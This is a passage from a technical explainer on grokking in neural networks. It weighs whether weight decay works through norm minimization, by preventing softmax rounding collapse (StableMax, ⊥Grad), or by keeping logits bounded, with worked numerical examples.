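The theorem requires a smooth loss, which rules out ReLU networks, although one with 100 hidden neurons drifted in the same way in the paper's experiments. It also requires the solutions near the path to form a smooth surface of minima, without corners or crossings. Most importantly, the path without weight decay must stay bounded so that the fast phase converges.

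### New features without a softmax

In the two-weight example, decay only rebalances fixed inputs. A network that learns modular addition has to build something new, the circles on which it places the numbers. Muşat tested whether norm minimization alone can do this. He took a two-layer network with squared loss and assumed that its second layer always has the smallest weights that fit the data. The squared norm of the whole network then depends only on the first layer, W₁:

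‖W₁‖² + Tr(Yᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y)

H holds the hidden activations for the training examples and Y the correct answers. The trace is the smallest squared norm the second layer needs to produce the answers from the hidden activations, so changing the first layer can lower the total if the new activations let the second layer use smaller weights. Muşat simulated gradient descent on this total for modular addition. The training loss was exactly zero throughout, the network generalized after about 1,000 steps, and the first layer developed circular features. The simulation contained no softmax and no classification gradient, so nothing in it could round to zero or saturate.

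*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) describes how features change in terms of the errors that weight decay leaves. Its main tool is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how much a gradient step taken to correct one training output moves each of the others. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs, and its eigenvalue Λ measures how easily the network's current features can produce that pattern.

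Their first theorem covers squared loss with an L2 penalty, for networks whose outputs grow by c^D when all the weights grow by c. If the kernel stays fixed, the network never quite fits the data. The share of each pattern that remains as error is

Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

with λ scaled to the normalization of the loss. For D = 2 and λ = 0.01, a pattern with Λ = 10 keeps an error of 0.2%, while one with Λ = 0.1 keeps 17%. Decay pulls all outputs towards zero, and the loss gradient can only pull back where an error remains. The largest relative errors sit in the patterns that the current features represent worst.

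These errors are small enough to leave training accuracy at 100%, but they keep supplying a gradient, which can strengthen the weak features. For a single pattern in a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues derive

dΛ/dt ≈ 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers and a measures how strongly an error in the pattern strengthens the features behind it. The factor 2λ in front sets the pace, so growth takes a time of order 1/λ, and at λ = 0 it stops. If λ is too large, Λ levels off before the network can generalize, and a still larger λ prevents it from fitting the training data.

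This account is consistent with the norm-minimizing drift, because the leftover error supplies the force that keeps the weights on the set of solutions. It also resembles the stabilizer view in that weight decay maintains a training signal that would otherwise vanish once the network has fitted its data, although here the loss is squared error and no softmax is involved.

The formula for the leftover error is a theorem, but the growth equation rests on approximations, because it follows one pattern in isolation and takes a to be positive and roughly constant. In a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 97, the periodic structure of the kernel did keep strengthening between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already saturated for much of that time. Pracher and colleagues also trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23 over a grid of learning rates η and decay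 strengths λ. The step at which test accuracy first reached 10% grew in proportion to 1/(ηλ), and the same scaling held for 1,890 transformers at 80% accuracy. The researchers fitted the theoretical boundaries between memorizing and grokking to the grid of results they were compared with, so the agreement supports the shape of those boundaries but not the predicted amount of feature growth.

Pracher and colleagues warn that the timing cannot establish feature learning, since linear models with fixed features show the same timing. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives a full proof of grokking in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty). Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solves the late phase of linear models trained with momentum β and finds a delay proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), so a momentum of 0.9 makes the delay ten times shorter than with no momentum. Not every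 slow stage follows this timing. In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), a weak signal makes the useful feature slow to learn, but the network still learns it well before the stage that takes a time of order 1/λ.

### Cross-entropy has no perfect fit

The standard grokking experiments use cross-entropy, which a network can keep lowering by scaling up its logits. Without decay, the weights therefore keep growing and the fast phase has no end point. Boursier and colleagues exclude this case, noting that the set of solutions lies "at infinity", and leave it as an open problem.

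Under logistic loss, the network has no fixed set of solutions to reach first and drift along later, as a model with a single weight w and loss log(1 + e^(−w)) shows. Without decay, w grows without bound, roughly as the log of training time. With decay of strength λ, it settles where λw = 1/(1 + e^w), which is at about 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 7.2 for λ = 0.0001. This resting point moves off to infinity as λ approaches zero.

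Lyu and colleagues fill part of this gap with a theorem about two-class classification. The loss is e^(−m), where m is the margin, which approximates cross-entropy when m is large. The networks are smooth and homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights by c scales the outputs by c^L. Training starts from weights of size α, arranged so that the network initially outputs zero. The theorem applies when α is very large and the weight decay λ is correspondingly small.

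Large weights amplify small changes. At time t the norm is about αe^(−λt) times its unscaled starting value, and the outputs carry a factor (αe^(−λt))^L, so the network can fit its training data by turning its weight vector very slightly. It then behaves like a linear classifier built on the features it had at the start. Decay meanwhile wears the amplification away. When αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1, at

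t ≈ (log α)/λ

a slight turn no longer suffices and the features have to change. Soon afterwards the weights reach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin, which is the smallest training margin divided by the weight norm to the power L. For very large α, the switch is brief compared with the wait before it, which would explain why grokking looks sudden.

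Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with cross-entropy loss and plain gradient descent, using learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001. The network reached 100% training accuracy within a million steps and took about ten times as many to generalize. The timescale of weight decay, 1/(ηλ), is five million steps. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without decay, the network still generalized eventually, but gradually, so weight decay was not the only cause of generalization in this setting.

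Under the same theory, weight decay can also do harm. Lyu and colleagues used a simple network that computes a linear function of its inputs, but with squared weights. Early in training it tends toward solutions that spread weight over many inputs, and later toward sparse ones. When the correct answer depended on three inputs out of 100,000, the network grokked from 256 examples. When they generated the labels from a direction that suited the early tendency, test accuracy reached 100% and much later fell to nearly 50%, which they call *misgrokking*.

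Minimizing the norm helps only if the smallest-norm solution suits the task, and the choice of norm also matters. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, construct a family of penalties for linear regression with a sparse target and far more features than examples. Every penalty gives an exact fit to the training data, but as a single parameter crosses a threshold, the test error jumps from zero to that of a model that always predicts zero. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) induces grokking with penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights, and the ordinary weight norm often grows while those networks generalize. An explanation based on norm therefore needs a separate reason why the fit with the smallest norm is the general rule. For modular addition, Muşat's simulation and the evidence on circuit efficiency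 provide one.

### A formula for the delay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, sharpen the timing argument into a law. Up to a constant factor, the number of steps between memorizing and generalizing is

(1/(ηλ)) · log(‖θ_mem‖²/‖θ_post‖²)

where θ_mem are the weights when the network has memorized its data and θ_post the weights after grokking. The derivation assumes that perfect fits with zero gradient exist and that the learning rate is at most λ divided by a bound on how fast the gradient changes. The memorizing solution must also have the larger norm, and the optimizer must reach it before decay shrinks the weights away. Stochastic gradient descent failed this last condition at η = 0.001 and λ = 1, where the weights collapsed to almost nothing without ever fitting the data. On sparse parity, where the answer is whether a few chosen bits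 contain an odd number of ones, the norm rose during training and none of 15 runs had a delay.

For addition modulo 97 with AdamW, the squared norm was typically about 3,900 at memorization and 300 after grokking. The mean delay over ten runs was 1,000 steps, and the formula with a fitted rate gave 1,251. The formula did not predict the differences in delay between runs. The run with the longest predicted delay, 1,368 steps, had one of the shortest actual delays, 800 steps.

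Weight decay at ηλ = 0.1% per step takes 0.1% off every weight, and so about 0.2% off the squared norm. Truong and colleagues found that the squared norm shrank by about 0.14% per step, which is slower than decay alone would produce, but they compared this with 0.1% and concluded that AdamW amplifies decay. A follow-up paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), uses the rate 2ηλ and, with a different way of fitting the curve, finds that the squared norm of one-layer transformers shrinks at about a quarter of that rate. Some slowing is expected, since the training data hold part of the weights in place. In the two-weight example, the difference between the weights shrinks freely while their sum stays at 2.

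After calibration on a single setting, the corrected law predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, over a 41-fold range of delays. Learning rate and decay strength seem to account for most of this accuracy. In a separate regression, the norm ratio accounted for only 8% of the variation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) similarly reports that the norm at memorization was unrelated to the time of grokking in 14 runs with a real delay. But the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all 14, and runs whose norm fell faster grokked sooner.

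A falling norm is also not enough for grokking. According to the follow-up, the weight vector has to turn by about 47 degrees before the network generalizes. In six runs where Truong and colleagues froze the norm or removed decay after memorization, the vector turned by only about 12 degrees and none of the networks grokked.

Their theorem that a delay requires a falling norm applies only with weight decay and under the conditions above. Networks can also grok without weight decay while their norm grows. The student networks of Singh and colleagues did so, and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) cites work by Golechha in which networks grokked this way on images and film reviews.

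### Cross-entropy with AdamW

All of these theorems assume exact arithmetic, so they prove that weight decay can cause grokking without rounding errors. Under squared loss, they also prove that weight decay changes which solution the network reaches, because gradient flow without it stops at the first perfect fit. For cross-entropy, the result of Lyu and colleagues covers smooth networks with two classes, in the limit of very large starting weights. The usual transformer instead has 97 or 113 classes and ordinary starting weights, and it is trained using AdamW with λ = 1.

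The optimizer is the harder problem for this argument. In gradient flow, the loss gradient shrinks as the network nears a perfect fit, until weight decay can determine how the weights move. AdamW's steps don't necessarily shrink with the gradient. Truong and colleagues state that their contraction theorem does not extend to AdamW, so they measure the contraction rate instead.

Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, prove that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the training loss with no single weight larger than 1/λ in size. The theorem does not show that AdamW favors a smaller norm within this limit. In the two-weight example with λ = 0.01, the limit is 100, so (0, 2) and (1, 1) both satisfy the conditions. AdamW would still end up near (1, 1) there, because both weights receive identical gradient steps and only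 decay changes the difference between them, but that follows from the symmetry of the example rather than from the theorem.

The contrast is starker under cross-entropy, because a homogeneous network that classifies all its training examples correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights. Any end point allowed by the theorem therefore has at least one weight at the limit. In the grokking experiments, however, the weight norm falls as the networks generalize. Such an end point does not describe the stretch of training in which grokking happens, whatever AdamW might converge to eventually, and no theorem yet shows that AdamW minimizes the norm during that stretch.

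The measured fall in the norm only partly fills that gap, because under cross-entropy a smaller norm usually also means smaller logits. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* treats the two as complementary, with norm minimization describing where the weights go and logit size largely determining how long they take to get there.

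## The case that weight decay prevents rounding errors in the softmax

The theorems about weight norm assume exact arithmetic, but real networks train with rounded numbers. Prieto and colleagues argue that this difference explains why networks so often need weight decay to grok. On their account, gradient descent would eventually find the general rule without weight decay if rounding errors in the softmax didn't stop it first.

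### How the gradient becomes zero

On an example that the network gets right, standard code subtracts the correct class's logit z_t from every logit before taking exponentials, which makes the softmax denominator 1 + e^(−m). The loss and the gradients both depend on this denominator:

1. The loss is the logarithm of the denominator.
2. The gradient on the correct logit is the probability of the correct class minus 1, or 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1.
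3. The gradient on a wrong logit z_j is the probability of that class, e^(z_j − z_t)/(1 + e^(−m)).

Once the denominator rounds to 1, the loss is log 1 = 0, and the gradient on the correct logit is 1/1 − 1 = 0. The gradients on the wrong logits survive because the code never adds their numerators to 1. For the logits (9, −9, −9), the results are:

| | Exact | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials after subtracting 9 | 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | the same |
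| Denominator | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient on each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

The logits still contain enough information to compute the gradient correctly. Writing the same gradient as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)) gives the correct value in fp32, and Barron and colleagues base a corrected cross-entropy on this.

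Losing the correct logit's gradient matters, even though it is only one gradient out of three, or one out of 113 in addition modulo 113, because it is as large as all the others combined. If the 112 wrong answers are equally unlikely, the correct logit's gradient is 112 times as large as that of any wrong one. If gradient descent acted on the logits directly, the remaining gradients would widen the margin at less than 1% of the normal speed.

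Collapse affects each example separately, so training can continue while some examples contribute nothing to the correct-class gradient. In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about 130,000 tokens (pieces of text) per step and found that roughly 4,000 of them, all highly predictable, such as those in "example.org", had a loss of exactly zero. On a small arithmetic table without noise, nearly every example can collapse.

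### The precision thresholds

A format with p significant binary digits has a gap of 2^(−(p−1)) between 1 and the next larger number. Computers normally round to the nearest number they can store, so adding anything up to half of this gap to 1 gives 1. Collapse therefore begins when e^(−m) ≤ 2^(−p), which means

m ≥ p log 2

with the natural logarithm.

| Format | Significant bits p | Threshold p log 2 | (p − 1) log 2 |
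|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| fp32 | 24 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| fp64 | 53 | 36.7 | 36.0 |

The thresholds that Barron and colleagues report match the third column. Liu, Cao and colleagues give about 16 for fp32 because they count any number smaller than the whole gap between 1 and the next fp32 number as lost. That would be right if the computer cut off extra digits. With rounding to nearest, a margin between 15.9 and 16.6 makes the denominator round up to the next number above 1, so the gradient on the correct logit is −1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is nonzero but up to twice its true size.

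The two papers also measure the margin differently. Liu, Cao and colleagues use the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong one. If all 112 wrong logits in addition modulo 113 lie 16.6 below the correct one, that gap is 16.6, but the logit margin, which combines the wrong logits, is only 11.9. In fp32, the computer can add the sum of the 112 wrong terms to 1, but it loses every term if it adds them to 1 one at a time. With many classes, the exact onset of collapse can therefore depend on the order of addition.

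### Learning stops when collapse begins

Prieto and colleagues tested the account on addition modulo 113, using a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 200 neurons. They trained it with cross-entropy loss and AdamW without weight decay (λ = 0), using the whole training set at every step. They varied the share of pairs used for training (40%, 60% or 70%) and the precision of the softmax calculation (float16, float32 or float64). At each of 20,000 epochs, they counted the training examples on which the softmax had collapsed.

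With 60% of the pairs, test accuracy began to rise without any weight decay but stopped rising when collapse set in. Collapse began earlier in float32 than in float64, and earliest in float16, so test accuracy was highest in float64 and lowest in float16. With 40% of the pairs, test accuracy stayed at chance, even in float64.

The results with larger training sets are the best evidence for the rounding account, because changing the precision moved the point at which learning stopped even though the network, data and loss function stayed the same. The account could also explain why weight decay matters more when data are scarce. A network memorizes a small training set sooner, so its logits start growing earlier, and the softmax can collapse before the network has learned anything general. With more data, the network has time to learn the general rule first.

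Prieto and colleagues tested whether easy memorization is the problem by replacing the one-hot inputs with a random 14-digit binary vector for each number, which makes the pairs harder to memorize. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization. This fits the rounding account, but the efficiency theory also predicts no delay if the network memorizes no faster than it learns the general rule.

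The failure at 40% is harder to interpret. Prieto and colleagues attribute it to collapse that comes before any progress, and conclude that more digits can only postpone the problem. A rough calculation shows why the delay might be so short. Under plain gradient descent on the logits, the margin grows roughly as the logarithm of time, so reaching the fp64 threshold of 36.7 would take about 500 million times as long as reaching the fp32 threshold of 16.6. But AdamW keeps taking steps of similar length while the gradients shrink. In a network with three layers of weights and no biases, the logits grow as the cube of the weights, so weights only 30% larger would raise the margin from the first threshold to the second.

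Liu, Cao and colleagues, however, think that training runs of normal length generally don't reach the float64 threshold. The constant ε in AdamW may explain some of the disagreement. Prieto and colleagues found that a large ε could end grokking before softmax collapse, because ε dominates the update's denominator once the gradients are tiny. A network that fails to grok in float64 may therefore have failed for a reason other than rounding.

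The same doubt applies to the network that Nanda and colleagues trained at λ = 0. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda's group used fp64 to limit rounding errors, as did Varma's, so the network's softmax would have collapsed only at a margin of about 36.7.

### Collapse without AdamW

To check whether AdamW caused the pattern, Prieto and colleagues repeated some of the runs with stochastic gradient descent, dividing the learning rate at each step by the norm of the whole gradient. Softmax collapse again stopped grokking in these runs.

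They could not run this test with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate because of a different rounding error. As the loss falls, the updates become so small that subtracting them from the weights changes nothing. Near 0.1, for example, fp32 numbers are about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 does not change unless its gradient exceeds about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. In a perceptron trained on 30% of the pairs, the share of updates lost this way rose substantially during training, while the number of exactly zero gradients stayed stable. Repairing the softmax would not have helped this network. AdamW mostly avoids the problem because it rescales small gradients before applying them.

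### Forcing the collapse

In the precision runs, learning stopped at about the time of collapse, but the missing gradient may not have been the cause. To test this, Prieto and colleagues took a network that normally generalized and removed the gradient on the correct logits from epoch 6,000 onwards. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had in the runs where collapse occurred naturally.

They did this by multiplying the correct logits by zero at every step, which changes the loss as well as the gradient. The logits (9, −9, −9) become (0, −9, −9), so the loss rises from 0.00000003 to about 0.00025, and the gradients on the wrong logits become about 8,000 times larger. In a natural collapse, the correct logit keeps its value and the other gradients stay tiny. The experiment shows that gradients on the wrong logits were not enough to keep the network generalizing, even when they were much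 stronger than usual. But the network may have stopped for a different reason than in a natural collapse, because it was training on a different loss. A cleaner test would have kept the correct logit's value and blocked only its gradient.

### Collapse can also restart learning

The gradients that remain after a collapse can still cause harm. In exact arithmetic, the gradients on all the logits of an example sum to zero, so the average of the last layer's weights across the classes does not change. Liu, Cao and colleagues prove that after a collapse this average drifts away from the average output of the previous layer. The drift pushes that output in the opposite direction, and under their assumptions both averages grow exponentially.

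Eventually the margins of some examples fall back below the threshold and their gradients return. Adam's steps are still scaled for much smaller gradients, so the next step is about 50 times larger than the one before. The loss spikes, producing one of the slingshots that Nanda and colleagues had linked to low precision. Computing only the loss in float64 eliminated the spikes.

On division modulo 97 without weight decay, test accuracy jumped with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Rounding errors may therefore have helped this network generalize. Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots can lead to grokking because they move the network out of full collapse. This would reconcile the result with their account, but it would also mean that collapse often only pauses learning.

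### Weight decay and collapse on handwritten digits

Most of these experiments don't use weight decay. The most direct evidence on how it affects softmax collapse comes from MNIST, where Prieto and colleagues repeated an experiment by Liu, Zhong and Tegmark using 200 training images. They multiplied the starting weights by 100, which makes the logits a million times larger in a three-layer network without biases. The softmax therefore collapsed on nearly every training image from early on.

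Without weight decay, the collapse rate reached 100% and test accuracy stopped improving. With decay, the weight norm fell, the collapse rate dropped below 100%, and test accuracy rose again. The rounding account predicts this sequence. But an explanation based on the weight norm alone also predicts better test accuracy as the norm falls, and decay lowered the norm and the collapse rate together. The experiment shows that decay can undo a collapse, but not how much of the later improvement came from restored gradients.

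### StableMax

To separate collapse from weight decay, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

The probability of class k is then s(z_k) divided by the sum of s(z_j) over all classes. They call this StableMax. It is the ordinary softmax applied to compressed logits g(z), where

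g(x) = log(1 + x) for x ≥ 0, and g(x) = −log(1 − x) for x < 0

because e^(g(x)) = s(x). For the logits (9, −9, −9), s gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. The compressed logits are 2.3, −2.3 and −2.3, and the probability of the correct class is 0.98 instead of 0.99999997. With logits of the form (z, −z, −z), the ordinary softmax collapses in fp32 at z ≈ 8.7, while StableMax does so only at z ≈ 5,800.

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of perceptron with StableMax and no weight decay. The network grokked addition modulo 113 when trained on 40% of the pairs, a setting in which the ordinary softmax had stayed at random guessing at every precision. It also grokked multiplication modulo 113 and a sparse parity task, in which the answer depends on 3 out of 40 bits. The weight norm increased substantially on all three tasks, as it had in the student networks of Singh and colleagues.

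In a network trained on addition without weight decay, the output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as they were in the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with decay. Prieto and colleagues call this evidence "very superficial", but it suggests that a network can learn the rotation rule, or something similar, without decay to clean up a memorizing circuit.

Logits still grow large under StableMax. In networks trained with StableMax and λ = 1 on addition modulo 31, Barron and colleagues measured final logit margins of about 3,200 to 6,300 in fp32, with average test accuracy above 95%. A margin of 20 would already have been too large for the ordinary softmax. Networks can therefore generalize with large logits if the loss function still provides a usable gradient.

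From all this, Prieto and colleagues conclude that grokking requires neither regularization nor a change in the weight norm, and that gradient descent leads to it "by default" unless softmax collapse intervenes. Weight decay, on this view, does not have to make the general rule more attractive than memorizing. It pulls back the growing weights, which keeps the gradient alive until gradient descent has found the rule. (They attribute the growth itself to naive loss minimization.)

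Prieto and colleagues' claim about what happens by default goes further than their results. Squared loss involves no softmax that could collapse, and networks with one hidden layer trained on it did grok without weight decay, but deeper networks did not, at any output scale they tried. Something other than softmax collapse can therefore also prevent a network without weight decay from generalizing.

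### The objection that StableMax changes the loss

StableMax avoids the softmax's rounding errors by changing the loss function. The new loss may lead to a different solution, so networks could grok under StableMax for reasons unrelated to rounding.

The theory of margins gives this objection some support. For two classes with logits z and −z, the StableMax loss is log(1 + 1/(1 + z)²), or about 1/(1 + z)² when z is large, while softmax cross-entropy falls as e^(−2z). A loss that falls exponentially can rank the same solutions differently from one that falls as a power.

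Suppose a training set has 100 examples. Solution A gives every example a score of 10, while solution B gives 99 examples a score of 20 and one example a score of 8. Growing the weights multiplies every score by some factor s. The total exponential loss is then 100e^(−10s) for A and about e^(−8s) for B. Once s exceeds 2.3, A has the lower loss, because nearly all of B's loss comes from its lowest-scoring example. If the loss on an example with score z were 1/z² instead, the totals would be 1/s² for A and 0.26/s² for B, so B would have the lower loss at every scale.

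*Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* turned this into a general condition for linear models with a vanishing penalty on the weights. A loss C leads to the solution that maximizes the smallest margin if C(t(1 − δ))/C(t) grows without limit as t increases, for every small positive δ. The ratio is e^(δt) for C(t) = e^(−t), which meets the condition, and the constant 1/(1 − δ)² for C(t) = 1/t², which does not. Cross-entropy also meets the condition, and the paper gives power losses such as 1/t as counterexamples.

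Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, extended the comparison to linear models trained by gradient descent without any penalty. If the weights settle on a direction under either gradient descent or a vanishing penalty, they settle on the same direction under both. One of their example losses, (1 + z)^(−2), is the form that StableMax takes for two classes, and it leads to a different direction from the exponential loss. For the loss z^(−2), they show that on some datasets of n examples the chosen direction has a margin of only about n^(−1/3), while another direction's margin stays constant as n grows.

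These theorems cover linear models in the limit of long training, so they don't establish which solution a perceptron reaches under StableMax. But they mean we can't assume it is the solution cross-entropy would have reached without rounding. They also weaken the possible explanation that a growing margin drives generalization once collapse is prevented. In exact arithmetic, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the normalized margin of a homogeneous network, and Prieto and colleagues point out that collapse stops this. But the networks that grokked most clearly without weight decay were trained on a loss that need not maximize the margin even in linear models.

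The objection is less convincing as a full explanation of the StableMax results. People usually assume that large margins help a network generalize. If so, a loss that no longer guarantees large margins should make grokking harder. The new loss could cause grokking only if it favored the general rule for some other reason.

Results on ordinary tasks confirm that StableMax does more than repair rounding. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Prieto and colleagues got 65.9% accuracy with StableMax and 69.3% with softmax. A small GPT-2 language model ranked the correct token in its top five 51.9% of the time with StableMax and 60.5% with softmax. The two were almost equal on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection.

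### Other ways to prevent collapse

Prieto and colleagues tried three alternatives to StableMax. The first, a Taylor softmax, subtracts the smallest logit and then replaces e^x with the first three terms of its series, 1 + x + x²/2. Networks grokked without weight decay, and did so faster than with StableMax. However, Prieto and colleagues note that the subtraction introduces some regularization, similar to a penalty on the size of the logits. The result shows that the exact form of StableMax isn't essential, but the Taylor softmax also falls as a power of the logits, so it doesn't answer the objection about the loss function.

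Label smoothing keeps the exponential but lowers the target probability of the correct class. If the target is 0.9, for example, the loss is lowest at a logit margin of log 9, or about 2.2, and increasing the margin further raises the loss. Label smoothing prevented collapse, but the network generalized only partly. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to another bias that label smoothing introduces, which may be right. Liu, Cao and colleagues found that label smoothing also causes loss spikes unrelated to rounding. Still, preventing collapse was not enough for full generalization here, and if label smoothing can change the result through its effect on the loss, so can StableMax.

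The third alternative was to divide the logits by a temperature of 100,000 before the softmax. This keeps the exponential form of the loss, so grokking in such a run would have been good evidence against the objection. But the network can cancel the division by growing its weights, and with three layers and no biases, weights about 46 times larger are enough. The temperature delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

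Two other observations avoid the objection because they leave the loss function unchanged. The first is the comparison between float32 and float64 with 60% of the pairs. Prieto and colleagues made the second by accident when they rewrote PyTorch's log-softmax function without its official GPU code. The two versions are mathematically identical, but networks trained with the rewritten one kept learning after the loss had reached exactly zero and did better on grokking tasks. They eventually stopped learning too. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in how PyTorch calculates gradients. Together, these observations make a good case that rounding can cut grokking short, though neither shows that exact arithmetic alone would have let the network grok from 40% of the pairs.

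For that smaller training set, the evidence comes from losses that also change the size of the gradient. At the logits (9, −9, −9), the gradient on the correct logit is −0.002 under StableMax, about 64,000 times the exact cross-entropy gradient. A network could therefore learn much faster under StableMax even in exact arithmetic.

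## The case that weight decay keeps logits and step sizes in a useful range

Even in exact arithmetic, large logits shrink the cross-entropy gradient, and large weights change direction less with each step. On this view, weight decay helps by limiting the growth of both, whether or not softmax collapse would otherwise occur. This explanation also doesn't require the generalizing solution to have a smaller weight norm than the memorizing one.

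### Lowering the loss without changing an answer

Naive loss minimization, as Prieto and colleagues call it, lowers the loss by scaling up all the logits without changing any answer. To see when this is sure to work, write the loss on an example with correct class t as

log(1 + Σ_{j≠t} e^{−(z_t − z_j)})

When the network classifies an example correctly, the correct class's logit z_t is larger than every other logit z_j. Scaling up the logits widens each gap z_t − z_j, so each term exp(−(z_t − z_j)) in the cross-entropy loss shrinks and the loss falls. When the network gets an example wrong, at least one gap is negative, and scaling makes it more negative, which can raise the loss. Scaling up the logits is therefore guaranteed to lower the training loss only after the network has memorized its whole training set.

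In a homogeneous network, increasing all the weights by the same factor scales the logits in this way. Networks with biases are not homogeneous, but scaling up just their last layer has the same effect on the logits.

To measure how much of the training went into this scaling, Prieto and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each update and the weights, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. After the networks had fitted their training data, the similarity rose quickly, reaching 0.9 in the output layers. It rose in perceptrons with and without biases, and in a one-layer transformer, where it was highest in the first and last weight matrices. For comparison, a random update to the 22,600 output-layer weights of the perceptron for addition modulo 113 would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.007.

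A high cosine could mean that the network still has useful changes to make but most of each update only scales the weights. It could also mean that the network has nearly settled on a direction, since, according to theorems about homogeneous networks, the gradient lines up with the weights as their direction converges. One way to tell these apart is to remove the scaling from the updates and see whether anything useful remains.

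### Removing the scaling from the gradient

Prieto and colleagues did this with an optimizer they call ⊥Grad ("ortho-grad"). It subtracts the part of the gradient that is parallel to the weights and takes a step with the rest:

g⊥ = ∇L − (θ·∇L/‖θ‖²)θ

θ ← θ − ηg⊥

Suppose a network has just two weights, (3, 4), and the gradient is (−1, −0.5). The part of the gradient parallel to the weights is (−0.6, −0.8), which leaves g⊥ = (−0.4, 0.3). With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent moves the weights to (3.1, 4.05), and their norm grows from 5 to 5.10. ⊥Grad moves them to (3.04, 3.97), and the norm stays at 5.00. The second weight shrinks under ⊥Grad, although ordinary gradient descent would have increased it. A small enough step along −g⊥ still lowers the training loss unless g⊥ is zero.

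On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained with the ⊥Grad version of stochastic gradient descent and no weight decay reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with a range of decay strengths, using a perceptron trained on modular addition with AdamW. Stronger decay shortened the delay up to a point, but a strength of λ = 8 kept the network from fully generalizing. ⊥Grad was faster than the best decay setting, and its training and test accuracy reached 100% at almost the same time, whereas the networks with decay memorized first and generalized later.

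So the weights of the memorizing networks had not settled on a direction. The part of the gradient that changes their direction, which scaling overwhelms in ordinary training, was enough for the networks to learn the general rule quickly.

Prieto and colleagues use the same idea to explain why weight decay works only after a delay. At first, scaling up the weights lowers the cross-entropy by more than it raises the L2 penalty, so the weights keep growing. Once this stops being true, only changing the weights' direction lowers the total loss. Plots of the training paths fit this account. Gradient descent with decay first follows the same path as gradient descent without it, and test loss rises, but then it turns. ⊥Grad lowers both training and test loss from the start, although the run with decay ends at a lower loss.

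Rounding errors alone do not explain the difference in how quickly networks generalize. Networks trained with StableMax avoid softmax collapse but still generalize late, so something else must delay them, and weight growth is a good candidate. But ⊥Grad both limits logit growth and keeps the weights small enough for each step to change their direction appreciably, so its success does not show which effect matters.

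### Penalizing the logits instead of the weights

A more targeted intervention is to penalize the logits instead of the weights. When Prieto and colleagues added the norm of the logits to the loss, networks grokked without weight decay. The penalty's gradient with respect to the logits stays the same size as they grow, while the cross-entropy's gradient shrinks, so the logits stop growing where the two are equal in size.

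This result is hard to explain with the theory of circuit efficiency. Two circuits that produce the same logits on the training examples receive the same logit penalty, even if one needs twice the weight norm. Something other than the penalty must then favor the general rule, such as the path that gradient descent takes. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of large logits from those of rounding errors, though, because a penalty that limits the logits also prevents softmax collapse.

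Weight decay limits the logits too, even when the computer gets every gradient right. Barron and colleagues derive the limit for AdamW by asking when the update is zero. For a weight θ with a steady gradient g, this happens when

|g|/(|g| + ε) = λ|θ|

With ε = 10⁻⁸, weight decay λ = 1 and a weight of 0.1, decay balances AdamW's gradient update when the gradient falls to about 10⁻⁹. Since gradients shrink roughly as e^(−m), the logit margin m stops growing near log(1/ε) ≈ 18.4. Once gradients are far below ε, AdamW with decay behaves like training with an L2 penalty of strength ελ. Without decay, nothing balances the update and the margin keeps rising.

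In a test with a corrected cross-entropy and λ = 1, margins leveled off at 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, and average test accuracy was at least 99% for all three. As with StableMax, networks could generalize with very large logits. But they may have learned the rule before their margins grew that large, so the result provides little evidence about the logits that matter during the delay.

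### When bounded logits are not enough

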